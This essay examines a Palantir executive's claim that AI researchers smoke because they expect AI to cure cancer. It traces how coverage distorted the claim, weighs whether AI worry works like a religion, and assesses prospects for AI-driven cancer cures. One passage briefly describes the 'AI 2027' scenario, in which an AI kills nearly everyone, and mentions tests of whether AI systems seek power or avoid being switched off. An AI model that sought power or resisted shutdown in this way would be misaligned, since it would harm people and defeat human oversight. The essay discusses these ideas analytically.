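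Gruber had found the story through Ben Collins, the chief executive of the satirical newspaper The Onion. Collins pointed out on the social network Threads that The Onion had published a similar story 13 years earlier. The 2013 article is about a man who drinks five Diet Cokes a day and hopes doctors are working on a cure for whatever he is getting.

The Onion's joke is closer to what Avi Schiffmann told Business Insider about lung cancer than to what Sankar described. The cola drinker comforts himself with the thought of future medicine, but he already has the bad habit and would presumably keep it anyway. He isn't trying to impress anyone. Sankar's researchers supposedly took up smoking because they expected a cure, and wanted other people to see how sure they were. Still, the article shows that people were joking about bad habits and future cures long before the current AI boom, which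 makes it a bit more likely that Sankar had heard a version of an old joke.

### Was it Anthropic?

Gruber also guessed that if the story was true, "it's got to be Anthropic researchers specifically", and he added "Claude, Probably" to his headline. He said this was because Anthropic's researchers believe they are creating an AI god and think Claude is already conscious. For support, he linked to a September 29 New York Times article about Anthropic and Claude's morals.

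Gruber's guess therefore relies on Anthropic's reputation. He assumed that only someone with a religious attitude to AI would smoke because of it, which is reasonable if Sankar was right about the motive. He also assumed that such people work almost exclusively at Anthropic. That is much harder to defend, because Sankar attributes the worldview he was mocking to most AI researchers in the country, and effective altruists also work at OpenAI.

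The beliefs Gruber listed also don't quite explain why someone would risk smoking. A person could be certain that Claude is conscious and have no opinion about cancer research. Someone at Google who expects AI to transform medicine would have a better reason to smoke, even if they found the idea of a conscious chatbot ridiculous.

Sankar's claim doesn't single out a company either. He referred only to Silicon Valley and "AI researchers". Anthropic and its former employee Jacob Coxon came up elsewhere in the interview, so a listener might easily assume that the smokers work at Anthropic.

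Gizmodo reported that when he used the same religious image in 2025, he aimed it at "the secularists in Silicon Valley" and complained about "Frontier Labs" in the plural.

Palantir still does business with Anthropic, so Sankar had a reason not to name it even if he had it in mind, and we can infer little from his silence. Anthropic may be a somewhat better guess than any other single laboratory, but "it's got to be" is far too strong. The guess would also be hard to confirm by looking for smokers, since any large laboratory probably has a few.

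### Who didn't respond

No published response to the smoking remark has turned up from an AI researcher, an effective altruist, a cancer doctor or the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. But a passing mention in Mowshowitz's long, frequent roundups of AI news would be easy to miss, and researchers may well have joked about the remark in places that search engines don't index.

People had ordinary reasons to stay quiet. Sankar named no one, so no one had to defend themselves. A laboratory that denied the story would have looked humorless and kept it in the news. Effective altruists who wanted to answer Sankar also faced a more serious charge, since he had called their movement a doomsday cult in the same interview.

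Doctors are probably absent from the coverage mainly because reporters don't seem to have contacted any. An oncologist has no reason to comment on a television interview unless a reporter asks. TechSpot and Kuai Keji made the medical case against smoking themselves.

### How the claim changed as it spread

Coverage began to present the claim as fact on the day of the interview. In the post that Maxwell reproduced, Fireside Alpha introduced its clip by writing that Sankar "reveals" that AI researchers are taking up smoking. "Reveals" implies that the story is true, which "says" or "claims" would not have done.

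The most important change was to the motive. Sankar claimed that researchers smoke to signal their belief to each other. In nine of fourteen headlines about the remark, they smoke simply because they believe AI will cure cancer, with no mention of signaling. That is a more ordinary claim, about people who have stopped worrying about a risk, and it is closer to Schiffmann's joke. A reader who saw one of those headlines and then Schiffmann's line would naturally take the line as confirmation of Sankar's claim, although Schiffmann said nothing about signaling. Fortune's headline kept the original motive ("to prove they believe"), as did those of IBTimes UK and 凤凰网.

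Writers also made the group of smokers sound smaller. Sankar said "so many", but Fortune's opening line, The Next Web's subheading and TechSpot's headline use "some". سكاي نيوز عربية's *رهان غريب.. باحثون يدخنون إيمانا بقدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على علاج السرطان*, from the Arabic service of Sky News, has "a number of" researchers. In Malaysia, Utusan Malaysia's *Penyelidik merokok selepas yakin AI mampu sembuhkan kanser* (2026) has "segelintir" (a handful).

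The writers probably changed "so many" to "some" out of caution, since nobody could confirm "so many". But the change helped Sankar by removing the least believable part of his claim. People who might have doubted that a large share of AI researchers had taken up smoking will readily believe that a few have. "Some" also needed evidence, because nobody had produced even one example.

Ten of the fourteen headlines don't attribute the claim to Sankar or anyone else. Six of those ten articles do name him in the summary or opening paragraph. They include Italiano's (2026) *AI Researchers Are Specifically Picking Up Crushing Cigs*, on the men's entertainment site BroBible, and *Výzkumníci věří, že umělá inteligence vyléčí rakovinu plic, proto začínají kouřit* (2026), on the Czech news site Novinky, which also wrongly called Sankar the head of Palantir. The headline and summary of Amprazis's (2026)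 Greek article, *Παράνοια στη Silicon Valley* ("Paranoia in Silicon Valley"), present the smoking as fact without naming Sankar.

Some of the smaller changes are easiest to see next to the words in CBS's transcript.

| Sankar's words | Later version | Source of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| AI is "going to cure cancer" | AI will cure lung cancer | Novinky |
| The same words, with no date for the cure | AI will have found the cure before the smokers fall ill | Amprazis |
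| The same words, with no date for the cure | AI will cure cancer before it can kill them | Italiano |
| "a way of signaling to other researchers" | A "flex", in quotation marks | IBTimes UK |
| "So I will —" (he broke off) | "So I started smoking" | 凤凰网 |
| "the machine God of AGI" | A comparison with the game Warhammer 40,000 | 凤凰网 |

Amprazis and Italiano added deadlines, which are sensible guesses about what a smoker would have to believe but are stronger predictions than the one Sankar gave his imaginary researcher. "Flex", slang for showing off, is a fair summary of the remark, but the word isn't in the exchange, and TechSpot had used it earlier the same day.

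TechSpot also seems to be the origin of the Warhammer comparison. In Warhammer 40,000, a science-fiction war game, a future human empire worships machines. One sentence in TechSpot's article begins with the researchers' faith in "their Warhammer 40,000-like machine god" and continues with "Sankar claims". Neither the transcript extract nor the clip mentions the game. The comparison is the writer's own, but someone working quickly in another language could easily take it for Sankar's. The Chinese article follows TechSpot's in most other respects, including the order of the medical objections.

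The extra words about starting to smoke probably have a similar explanation. Sankar began a sentence with "So I will", dropped it and went on to the line about chips, and Kuai Keji completed the unfinished sentence. The guess is a good one, and the article makes clear that Sankar was describing somebody else's state of mind, but it puts words he never said in quotation marks.

The headline of Maxwell's SFist article blames the whole smoking fashion in Silicon Valley on researchers who believe that AI will cure cancer. Sankar's claim was narrower, and the article itself gives other causes.

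Maxwell's mistake in crediting Schiffmann's line to Fortune changes the order of events. Schiffmann made the remark before Sankar's interview. If he had made it to Fortune for its October 13 article, he would have been responding to Sankar's claim and more or less backing it up.

The third problem is Maxwell's statement that Sankar "ridiculed the idea that AI will eventually cure cancer". Sankar never said whether he expects a cure. Earlier in the article, Maxwell had reported more accurately that Sankar called the practice of smoking a delusion. IBTimes UK similarly wrote that Sankar "warns against hype replacing medical proof", though he said nothing about medical proof in the exchange.

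By October 16, the Norwegian paper Klassekampen had reported, without attributing the claim to Sankar, that AI researchers had put their running shoes on the shelf and that smoking had become a symbol of devotion to AI. It then said that not everyone was happy about this and gave Sankar as the example. A reader would conclude that the trend was well established and that a Palantir executive disapproved of it, but Sankar was the only person who had reported such a trend among AI researchers.

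## Do most AI researchers belong to a movement that works like a religion?

Most AI researchers probably don't belong to such a movement. Many people who build AI are worried about it, and some of the most influential have ties to effective altruism or to the rationalists, an overlapping community that grew up online. But nobody has confirmed Sankar's claim that "the vast majority" of American AI researchers share effective altruism's worldview, and whether it's even plausible depends on who counts as a researcher. The comparison with religion fits one community in the San Francisco Bay Area quite well, but it fits the profession as a whole much less well.

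### How many AI researchers are there?

Sankar's figure of roughly 2,000 AI researchers in America doesn't match any of the usual counts. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. That includes people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, but not those who only use AI tools in other jobs. The middle rows of the table show other estimates collected by the think tank EIG.

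| Who is counted | Number in the US | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI development workers (CSET) | 519,000 | March 2026 |
| AI jobs, from a report on technology talent | 285,235 | 2024 |
| AI professionals, including university researchers | 101,000 | 2025 |
| Workers with AI job titles | 90,000 | no date given |
| AI jobs, from a job-market tracker | 50,000 | January 2026 |
| Computer and information research scientists | 40,300 | 2024 |
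| AI researchers, according to Sankar | 2,000 | October 2026 |

Even the lowest of these estimates, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is 20 times Sankar's. It covers an occupation that includes people who don't work on AI.

Sankar most likely meant the people who develop the most advanced models at a handful of companies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a "small cadre" of elite researchers at OpenAI and its competitors, whose skills are so scarce that some pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. A figure in the low thousands is believable for people who do this work, though this is a guess. Sankar's claim about effective altruism is also most believable for this group.

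The definition of "AI researcher" also affects the estimated number of smokers. A group of 40,300 researchers would include about 1,170 smokers if they smoked at the same rate as Americans who went to graduate school.

### What do researchers say about extinction?

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they agree with effective altruism, so there is no direct test of "the vast majority". The closest substitute is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which is already old for this field. One version of its main question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

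The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high numbers, while at least half the researchers said 5% or less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that individual estimates run from effectively zero to near certainty, and lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. If most researchers had absorbed the same doomsday doctrine, we would expect their estimates to be closer together and the typical one to be well above 5%. Still, 5% is a lot for the end of humanity, so Sankar is right that the worry is common.

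He may also have met an unusual sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people at a Harvard event a similar question, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but people who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. Anyone who judged the views of people in AI by such events would overestimate how many expect a catastrophe.

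A better survey could reuse a question from a 2025 study by Field, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces, about how soon we should build AGI (never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible). It should then include questions about when respondents first became worried about AI, what prompted the worry, and when, if ever, they got involved in effective altruism. If most of the worried researchers joined the movement before they became worried, that would support Sankar.

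### Belonging, agreeing and worrying

Sankar said that researchers "subscribe" to the worldview of effective altruism, which could mean several things. William MacAskill, a philosopher who cofounded the movement, says in an interview with Mounk (*William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*) that people confuse its basic aim with more controversial ideas such as utilitarianism. Most AI researchers might well share that aim, but so might most nurses. Accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a view about AI, and someone who accepts it may simply give money for malaria nets.

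The worldview Sankar has in mind requires at least two more steps. One is a moral argument, which Mounk traces to the philosopher Derek Parfit, that we have obligations to people thousands of years in the future as well as to people far away. This makes preventing extinction extremely important. The other is the factual claim that AI could cause extinction. A researcher can accept the moral argument and think the factual claim is silly. People can also worry about AI without any of this philosophy, since those who think a machine might kill them and their children already have a good reason to object.

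*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that many AI researchers came to worry about AI by routes other than such a movement. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement, and Simon Willison, who writes a technology blog, gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, warn that AI development could accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development.

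Some signatories gave their reasons. Dawn Song pointed to tests in which AI agents discovered and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her, even though she kept updating her predictions. Laura Weidinger compared AI with electricity and wanted society to introduce it more deliberately. None of these reasons depends on effective altruism, and the first two are about what AI has done, the kind of evidence Sankar says the warnings lack.

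But we can't tell from the statement what share of researchers are worried. Its 1,324 signatories would be 66% of Sankar's 2,000 but only 3% of the 40,300 research scientists, and some may not be researchers or may live outside America. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to a view on extinction, which the statement never mentions. And some signatories may be effective altruists who didn't say so.

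An outsider could easily think that nearly everyone in AI agrees with the movement. Curi reports that the elite researchers are outspoken online and often clash with their employers, and that several of Jacob Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns after he resigned from Anthropic. Researchers who aren't worried have little reason to post about it. The worry has also spread well beyond the industry, mostly to people who have never been to an effective altruism meeting. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics see the attacks on the movement as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

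### What Pascal wrote

Sankar's other claim, that the belief is religious, starts from the phrase "God-shaped hole", which Pascal never wrote. The nearest passage is in the *Pensées*, his notes for a defense of Christianity, published in 1670, eight years after his death. Pascal writes there that everybody wants to be happy and that nobody without faith manages it. He took this as a sign that people were once truly happy and kept only an empty trace of it. He thought they try to fill the emptiness with whatever is around them, but fail because, in W. F. Trotter's translation, "the infinite abyss can only be filled by an infinite and immutable object", namely God.

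The popular version turns Pascal's idea into a psychological claim that people need religion but that something else can meet the need. Pascal would have said that AI researchers can't have filled the hole with AGI, because nothing finite can fill it.

Pascal also thought the problem was universal. He lists things that people have put in God's place, including the stars, cabbages, leeks, insects, war and adultery. So his diagnosis gives no reason to single out AI researchers, and would apply just as well to Sankar's devotion to American rearmament.

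### The case for the comparison

The comparison to religion is more convincing when it relies on what people do. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes a ceremony in December 2025 at which nearly 500 people met in a Berkeley music hall to contemplate the possible end of humanity. The ceremony included liturgical readings and a 28-person choir, and the chandeliers dimmed one by one. At the darkest point the organizer, Raymond Arnold, told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Some of those present worked for organizations that build AI or try to contain it.

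Arnold started the ceremony, called Secular Solstice, in 2011 with nineteen friends in a New York apartment. It has become the main festival of the rationalists, who believe they think more clearly than everyone else. Arnold has described his role, in earnest, as a "village priest". He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50% and thought the 2025 ceremony might be the last. According to Duncan, people from this community staff the AI laboratories, the safety institutes and the charities that fund them, and they marry and feud with one another across all of these organizations.

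That is a close community with rituals, a sort of priest and a story about the end of the world. Sankar's claim would be hard to dispute if it were only about the people in that hall. But 500 people is a small number compared with the whole profession, and many of them presumably don't work in AI. They are also mainly rationalists, and plenty of effective altruists have never sung at a Solstice, although the two movements share many members.

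Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, bases the case on the movement's ideas instead. TESCREAL stands for seven related ideologies, including transhumanism (the hope of using technology to transcend human limits), rationalism and effective altruism. Torres thinks they drive the effort to build a "Digital God". Torres is a former believer who worked as a research assistant to Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientist who popularized the Singularity, which he defines as a future period when technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil offered something close to salvation, but he also gave a civilization at that stage only a "better than even chance" of getting through, and joked that people had always accused him of optimism.

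Torres quotes a New York Times profile in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, enthuses to a friend in 2007 about one of Kurzweil's books. Amodei's big expectations therefore came before the technology, which fits Sankar's account. Torres isn't neutral, and is setting up an institute to oppose TESCREAL. Torres and Sankar both say that the people building AI are seeking a god, but Torres thinks the AI race is out of control, while Sankar wants America to win it.

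An essay published by the Social Science Research Council compares the fear of AI to religious prophecy, and cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. All the dates that have passed were wrong, which is a reminder that people are drawn to such stories. But the list could never include a correct prediction, because nobody would be left to add it. Most of the predictions also come from religious traditions, so their failure is weak evidence about the dangers of AI.

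A more practical reason to care whether the belief works like a religion is that fervor affects how people behave. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* warned that true believers who think they are living through an apocalyptic moment could seriously harm others. This would be a danger even if they were right about AI.

### The replies

Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff at Anthropic, answered the "God-shaped hole" charge in May 2026, five months before Sankar repeated it on CBS. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, she writes that "building God" is a running joke at Bay Area parties, some of which she hosts, and that nobody she has met means it literally. An outsider who missed the joke could easily give an account like Sankar's.

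Balwit also reverses his explanation. She says AI researchers' work keeps raising old questions about what people are and what comes after us, and some of them then become curious about religion. She denies that they are building God because they miss Him. She has started going to churches and synagogues, and she prays, so far without a clear answer.

Balwit's reply is decent, because if AGI had filled the hole, she shouldn't still feel that something is missing. But she admits that the charge lands "a glancing blow", because people who think about omniscience and immortality all day are already dealing with religious subjects. She is also a senior employee writing about her friends and her own company. Her essay is good evidence that Sankar's description doesn't fit everyone in the laboratories, but it can't show how many people the description does fit.

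Perhaps the most religious belief in the industry is that superintelligent AI deserves the future more than we do. Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley, told Qureshi in July about a man who worried that "the monkeys" (meaning humans) might still be in charge after AGI. Sun didn't think this belief was common in the AI laboratories.

Critics can also reject AI doom without calling anyone religious. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, disputes "AI 2027", a scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake, and Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way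 to find the truth.

Pinker, a psychologist, has doubted such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he argues that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't bring a wish to dominate. The usual answer is that an AI wouldn't need such a wish to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. This is a much better argument than the one about religion, because it's about AI and evidence can help settle it. For example, researchers can give AI systems harmless goals and test whether they try to gain resources or avoid being switched off. "AI 2027" also gives dates, so it can turn out to be wrong, and Sankar's complaint that the warnings are theological doesn't fit it very well.

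### Does it matter where a belief came from?

Even if most AI researchers got their beliefs from something like a church, those beliefs could be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers later found radiation left over from the hot early universe, and the Big Bang theory, which grew out of Lemaître's idea, is now standard. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief merely because of its origin.

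Where a belief came from does matter when we can't check it ourselves and have to rely on the people who hold it. Suppose you think a danger has a 1% chance of being real, and an expert who studies it is twice as likely to raise the alarm if it is real as if it isn't. If ten experts studied it separately and all raised the alarm, the odds would double ten times, raising your estimate from 1% to about 91%. If nine of them were only repeating the first, the odds would double just once, raising it to about 2%.

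Most real groups are somewhere in between. If *n* people make estimates and each pair of estimates has a correlation of *r*, their average is about as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. Even if people influenced one another only slightly, the effect could be large. For a group the size of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories, a hypothetical correlation of 0.1 would make 1,324 opinions about as reliable as 10 independent ones, and another thousand people would add almost no reliability.

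The views of people who aren't worried should be discounted in the same way. Executives and engineers who think AI is just a tool also learn from one another, and many make their living selling it.

The evidence behind a shared source also matters. Most doctors learned that smoking causes lung cancer from much the same textbooks, so their opinions aren't fully independent. We should believe them anyway, because the textbooks rest on studies of what happened to smokers. Nobody can do a study like that on human extinction. The best available substitutes are tests of what AI systems do now, like those Song mentioned, and the testimony of researchers who became worried because of something they saw.

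## How likely is AI to cure cancer within a smoker's lifetime?

AI is very unlikely to cure cancer by the mid-2030s, although the chief executive of Anthropic has told investors to expect roughly that. But someone who starts smoking at 30 in 2026 probably won't need a cure until the 2050s or later, and medicine could change enormously by then even if AI speeds up progress far less than its developers hope. The chance that by the late 2060s most people with lung cancer will live about as long as other people their age is perhaps slightly above 50%. This is a guess, because it depends mostly on how capable AI becomes, which nobody can forecast forty years ahead.

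### Where the expectation comes from

The most detailed version of the prediction comes from Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what AI could achieve if everything goes right. Amodei predicts that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. For cancer, he thinks that reductions of 95% or more in both new cases and deaths "seem possible", though he expects some rare and difficult cancers to persist. The five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

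Amodei's later statements are simpler and bolder. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). On November 10, Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which he says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes the founders' letter to investors, which more cautiously describes AI as "potentially curing" these diseases. Cancer kills around 600,000 Americans a year, so even a 95% cut would leave about 30,000 annual deaths, too many for cancer to count as a relic of the past.

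Three months before the video, in an August 15 post on X reproduced by Willison (2026), Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people think it is deceptive. He said that "actually curing cancer" would work. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments. He has made versions of this prediction since 2024, so he probably believes it, but the video came too early by the standard he set in August.

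Other AI leaders have said similar things. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, told CBS's "60 Minutes" in April 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within the next decade or so. In September 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer, but gave no date. According to *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026), Larry Ellison of Oracle said that AI could lead to a cancer vaccine devised within 48 hours.

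The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, made the more modest prediction that new AI supercomputers could help turn most cancers that are now fatal into "manageable conditions" within five to eight years (Fortune, 2025).

All these people had something to sell or a budget to defend. Still, the heads of the largest laboratories publicly predict a cure, so the part of Sankar's story about AI researchers expecting one is easy to believe.

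### Why "a cure for cancer" is many problems

Cancer is well over a hundred diseases in which cells multiply when they shouldn't. They start in different tissues, depend on different mutations and respond to different drugs. A treatment that clears one kind of leukemia may do nothing for a pancreatic tumor. Even lung cancer is several diseases, and doctors treat the fast-growing small-cell type differently from the rest.

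Lung cancer is the cancer that matters most to a smoker, and it is still among the deadliest. About 28% of American patients survive for five years, after allowing for deaths from other causes. The figure is around 65% when doctors find the tumor before it spreads, but only about 10% once it has reached distant organs. Close to half of patients already have cancer in distant organs at diagnosis, because a small lung tumor rarely causes symptoms.

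Surgeons can often cut out a tumor that hasn't spread, or doctors can destroy it with radiation. Patients with more advanced disease usually get drugs. Chemotherapy kills dividing cells, immunotherapy helps the immune system attack the tumor, and targeted drugs block a protein altered by a particular mutation. Immunotherapy was a major advance, but in a trial of 616 patients whose lung cancer had spread, adding the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy raised five-year survival only from about 11% to 19%.

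Targeted drugs have done better in some groups. Lorlatinib treats lung cancers with a change in the ALK gene, and in one trial 60% of the patients who took it were alive after five years without their cancer having progressed. However, only about one lung cancer in twenty has this change, and these cancers mostly occur in people who have smoked little or not at all. Smokers' tumors more often have mutations in the KRAS gene. In the trial that led to the approval of sotorasib, the first drug against a KRAS mutation, tumors shrank substantially in 37% of 124 patients, but half the patients got worse or died within about seven months.

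Drugs like this stop working largely because a tumor's cells aren't identical. TRACERx, a British project that follows lung cancer patients over time, took samples from several parts of each tumor. In its first 100 patients, typically about 30% of the mutations were present in only some of the cancer cells. A drug that attacks one of those mutations leaves the cells that lack it alive.

A few drug-resistant cells can make a cancer hard to cure. Suppose a tumor has a billion cells, about a cubic centimeter, and one cell in ten million resists a certain drug. The drug kills nearly all of them and the scan looks good, but the tumor grows back from the 100 resistant cells that remain. Now suppose one cell in ten million resists a second drug, for unrelated reasons. Only one cell in 100 trillion would resist both drugs, so a tumor this size would probably contain none.

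Combining drugs can work even when each fails alone, as it did for HIV. In cancer, it is hard to find several drugs that a patient can tolerate together and for which no single mutation causes resistance to them all. A larger tumor is also more likely to contain cells that resist the whole combination, which is another reason late detection is dangerous.

### Can AI find cures faster?

Amodei's argument mainly concerns how quickly scientists make discoveries. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He says a small number of people make these discoveries, often later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but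 took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. If progress is limited by a shortage of clever people who make connections, millions of copies of a clever AI should help a great deal. Amodei guesses that they could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

The history of sotorasib supports him. Researchers found KRAS mutations in human tumors in 1982, but the protein is so smooth that many thought no drug could bind to it. Chemists found a usable pocket in 2013, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved sotorasib in 2021. Finding the pocket took 31 of those 39 years, and making and testing a drug took the other eight. If AI cut the first stage to three years and left the second unchanged, the whole process would take 11 years.

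The best argument against AI curing cancer within a smoker's lifetime is that it lacks the necessary information. Rich Law, a drug developer quoted in Marcus's *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026), says that data exists for less than 1% of biology. Dave Ricks, CEO of the drug company Eli Lilly, calls the map of biology "largely a blank page". According to Angelo, Ricks told a podcast in March that AI can predict protein structures well, but that this is perhaps one of a thousand kinds of problem in drug discovery. Ricks also said that general language models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry, and that he expected more from narrow models trained on specialized data.

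His opinion of language models may be out of date, since they have improved a great deal since March. In September, Amodei's company announced that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes. CNN reported in October that nobody yet knew what it does, so it is a promising sign rather than a treatment. But the point about data applies however good the models are, because even a very good model needs data, and nobody has collected it for most of what happens inside a tumor.

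Amodei answers that AI could act as a "virtual biologist" that decides which experiments to run, directs robots or people to run them, and invents better ways to measure the results. He says critics wrongly imagine it only analyzing the data people give it, when it could also produce the data that's missing. This is a good answer, but he admits it's a partial one, because cells and mice grow at their own speed and some experiments can't start until others finish. He therefore predicts a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one.

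His estimate for cancer also exceeds what the trend he cites would produce. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and infers that medicine is on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. So if AI delivered the 50 to 100 years of progress he predicts, at the usual pace, the result would fall short of his own 95% figure. He may expect progress to be faster than the trend, but then the trend isn't much support for his prediction.

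Much of the fall in cancer death rates also happened because people quit smoking, and that part of the decline can't help someone who has just started.

### Can trials go faster too?

Ricks calls randomized proof in humans "the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that delays everything else. A drug usually has to pass three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Law estimates that trials take five to eight years. An anonymous account that Marcus quotes says the 20 most recent drugs took a median of ten years, and a mean of 14, to get from the first human dose to approval. The account is a weak source, but its numbers are plausible. A typical drug that entered trials in late 2026 would then reach pharmacies in about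 2036, at the end of Amodei's decade.

Amodei thinks that trials are slow mostly because the drugs don't work well. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and it takes a huge study to tell a small benefit from luck. The statistics support him, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. He also points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators cleared in nine months.

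Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukemia, worked so well that the FDA approved it in 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it. Many people with this once-fatal leukemia now have close to a normal life expectancy. If AI could design a drug that effective for every cancer, clinical trials wouldn't delay those drugs for long.

But that disease depends on a single genetic fault in nearly every patient, whereas a smoker's lung tumor may contain hundreds of mutations or more. The vaccine isn't a great comparison either, because during a pandemic thousands of volunteers are exposed to the virus within weeks, so researchers quickly learn whether a vaccine protects them. Amodei is especially excited about drugs that would stop cancers at their earliest stage, but these are probably the slowest to test, because researchers would have to give them to healthy people and wait years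 to see who got ill. A reliable early sign in the blood or on a scan would speed up the trials, but researchers would first have to show that the sign predicts cancer deaths.

The number of patients available for trials also limits how many drugs researchers can test. Only about 7% of American adults with cancer join a treatment trial. If AI produced ten times as many promising drugs and each needed a trial as large as today's, about 70% would have to join. Better drugs would need smaller trials, and AI could help hospitals find suitable volunteers, but these changes would not remove the limit.

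The critics have a much better argument on the claim about a decade. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in health, also called it impossible. Ricks said it would be "amazing" but was "not likely", and he expects progress to be "steady and incremental".

But these objections are mostly about speed, and some of the same critics expect a lot of progress eventually. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company that develops cancer treatments, wrote that it was realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease like HIV. Trey Ideker, a scientist who uses AI to study cancer, told Fortune that AI and big data could "absolutely" make a massive dent in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone won't solve it. A researcher could agree with all of this and still expect a cure by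 2065.

### Where AI-designed drugs stood in late 2026

By late 2026, no clearly AI-designed cancer drug seems to have won approval. An exact count by trial phase is hard to give because companies apply the term "AI-designed" to almost anything that involved a computer. The table gives some of the best-known examples at different stages.

| Drug | Disease | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA reviewing it, decision due in March 2027 |
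| RLY-2608 (Relay Therapeutics) | Breast cancer | Phase 3 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Phase 2 result published in 2025 |
| Isomorphic Labs' own drugs | Cancer and immune diseases | Not yet in human trials |

Zasocitinib is the furthest along. In June it beat a competing pill from Bristol Myers Squibb in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The FDA's decision is due in mid-March (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). But the drug treats psoriasis, and some people would not count it as a product of AI because its inventors relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules.

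Rentosertib is a stronger example of a drug discovered with AI, since Insilico used AI both to choose the protein it targets and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and it tested the drug against a lung disease other than cancer.

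RLY-2608 is among the most advanced AI-assisted cancer drugs. Relay found it using long computer simulations of how its target protein moves. In results from 2025, about 50 people with advanced breast cancer took it alongside a hormone drug, and half of them went more than ten months before their disease progressed. The early trial had no comparison group, so the phase 3 trial is needed to determine whether the combination works better than existing treatment. Even if it does, holding the disease off for ten months is far from curing it.

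Isomorphic is the best test of what the AI laboratories themselves can do, because it grew out of DeepMind and is well funded. Hassabis first said its drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of 2025. *Google-backed AI drug discovery startup Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (Dastin and Sophia, 2026) reports that in January he moved the date to the end of 2026. On November 17, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced positive results in preclinical work, the stage before human trials, and said its first programs were still heading "towards clinical trials".

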